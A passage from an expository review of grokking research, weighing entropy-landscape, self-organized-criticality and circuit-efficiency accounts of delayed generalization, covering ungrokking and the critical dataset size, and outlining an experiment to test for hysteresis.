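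A barrier would appear as a band of low entropy between the memorizing and generalizing networks at low training loss. No such band appeared on either task the transformer could learn. The accuracy with the highest entropy also changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition requires a jump. On a third task, which the transformer never learned, even the networks with the highest entropy failed to generalize.

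Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to a glass. A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize gets stuck in a disordered arrangement and then rearranges very slowly. In their account, the optimizer lowers the training loss so fast that the network ends up in an unusual, memorizing state, where small gradients slow further movement. The generalizing state occupies far more volume, but the network takes a long time to reach it.

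Two further experiments support the idea that the delay depends on the route training takes. Holding the overall size of the weights at 30 removed most of the delay and kept training close to the states of highest entropy. A network trained with a custom optimizer, which adds noise and favors unexplored training losses, generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. The size of its weights rose to about 175, so a network does not need small weights to generalize.

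The missing barrier is weaker evidence than it seems. The entropy map reduces all the weights to two numbers, so it can show how plentiful networks of intermediate accuracy are, but not whether they lie on an easy path from memorization to generalization. Volume also matters only if a network explores at random, and the network in Nanda and colleagues' noiseless run did not. A follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), makes the related point that the entropy analysis establishes that generalizing solutions are accessible but does not describe how networks move toward them.

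Zhang and colleagues say their results overturn the first-order account, but they tested a different system. Rubin and colleagues' transition occurs in two-layer networks with weight decay as the noise varies. The entropy map describes a transformer at different levels of training loss, with fixed limits on the weights instead of weight decay. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement. For the standard transformer, slow movement without a barrier fits the noiseless run better than escape over a barrier.

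### Claims of self-organized criticality

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, proposes that grokking involves self-organized criticality, in which a system appears to move to a critical point without anyone tuning a parameter. The standard example is a sandpile, which keeps returning to a slope where avalanches of all sizes occur.

Wang takes the gradient at a given training step and assigns each weight to a node of an artificial random graph. Every node whose gradient exceeds a threshold passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbors, which may push them over the threshold too and start an avalanche. The largest avalanche grows with the number of weights $N$ roughly as $N^D$, and Wang tracks the exponent $D$ through training. In transformers learning addition modulo 59, $D$ averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards. In runs that never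 grokked, $D$ stayed above 1.

A companion paper, Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports a change in the opposite direction, from 0.90 to 1.20, for small networks learning XOR (deciding whether two bits differ). Wang interprets the two crossings as attraction to a shared critical point at $D=1$. But completely random gradients also give $D=1$, and any continuous quantity that starts on one side of a value and ends on the other must cross it. XOR has only four inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so that experiment had no delayed generalization either.

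The exponent may be a useful warning sign, since 100 to 200 epochs before grokking it already differed between runs that grokked and runs that did not. It is not evidence of self-organized criticality, which would require the system to stay near the critical point or keep returning to it, rather than pass through it once.

### Ungrokking and the critical amount of data

Varying a setting is most informative when done in both directions. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the whole addition table modulo 113, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, the networks could no longer solve the sums left out. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Final test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero as the remaining dataset shrank, and the curves for different strengths of weight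 decay almost coincided.

They had predicted both results. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while the weights a generalizing circuit needs do not depend on the number of examples. Weight decay favors whichever circuit gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing needs smaller weights than generalizing. Changing the strength of weight decay affects both circuits, so it should not change the critical size.

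Their simplified model can produce either a crossover or a first-order transition. Let $g$ and $m$ be the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits. On training examples only their sum matters, so weight decay divides a fixed total between them to minimize

$$P_g^2\,g^{2/\kappa} + P_m^2\,m^{2/\kappa},$$

where $P_g$ and $P_m$ are the weight sizes that each circuit needs at strength 1. The number $\kappa$ describes how quickly a circuit's output grows when all its weights grow. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the minimum is a mixture with

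$$\frac{g}{m} = \left(\frac{P_m}{P_g}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa=1.8$, if memorization needs 10% more parameter norm than generalization, the generalizing circuit is 5.6 times as strong as the memorizing one. The balance can therefore shift steeply with the amount of data, but there is only one stable state, and it moves smoothly. If $\kappa$ is above 2, adding a little of the missing circuit always raises the total loss. Both pure solutions are then stable, and the one with the lower loss changes at the critical dataset size, as in a first-order transition.

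Varma and colleagues looked for mixtures in 200 runs trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. This supports a crossover, but many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, so the six might have done the same with more training.

The datasets in these runs contained only 12 to 16% of the table, far below Bi and colleagues' boundary of 39 to 42%, where the transformers in the size test changed. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, but the length of training is an obvious possible explanation for much of the difference. If the boundary moves when training lasts longer, it has not yet been shown to be a property of the equilibria.

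### What a hysteresis test would need

Ungrokking shows that a grokked network can lose its generalization when the training rule changes. This alone does not show hysteresis, because a system with only one stable state also changes when a parameter is lowered and recovers when the parameter is raised again. Hysteresis requires two networks with the same training set and settings to end in different states because of their different histories.

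Varma and colleagues treat final accuracy as independent of a network's training history, since they describe ungrokking as a much faster way to find that accuracy than training a new network. This is hard to check because the time to grok rises extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, so a new network that is still memorizing may just need more time to grok.

A full test would start one group of networks in a grokked state and another in a memorizing state, then move both through the same range of dataset sizes in small steps, the first group downward and the second upward. At each size, both groups should train on the same sums until their weights stop changing. Gradually reducing the influence of the examples to be removed from full to zero, instead of deleting them, could make the change continuous. Using the whole training set for every training update would prevent batch noise from carrying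 networks over a barrier and hiding the second state.

The researchers would then repeat the sweep with several times as many training steps at each size. If the gap between the two groups kept shrinking, slow relaxation would be the cause. If the gap stopped shrinking, two stable states would exist at the same settings, and the bifurcations should be at the ends of the gap. At each end, the researchers could check whether the network recovers more and more slowly from small pushes before it leaves its state, as happens near a saddle-node bifurcation.
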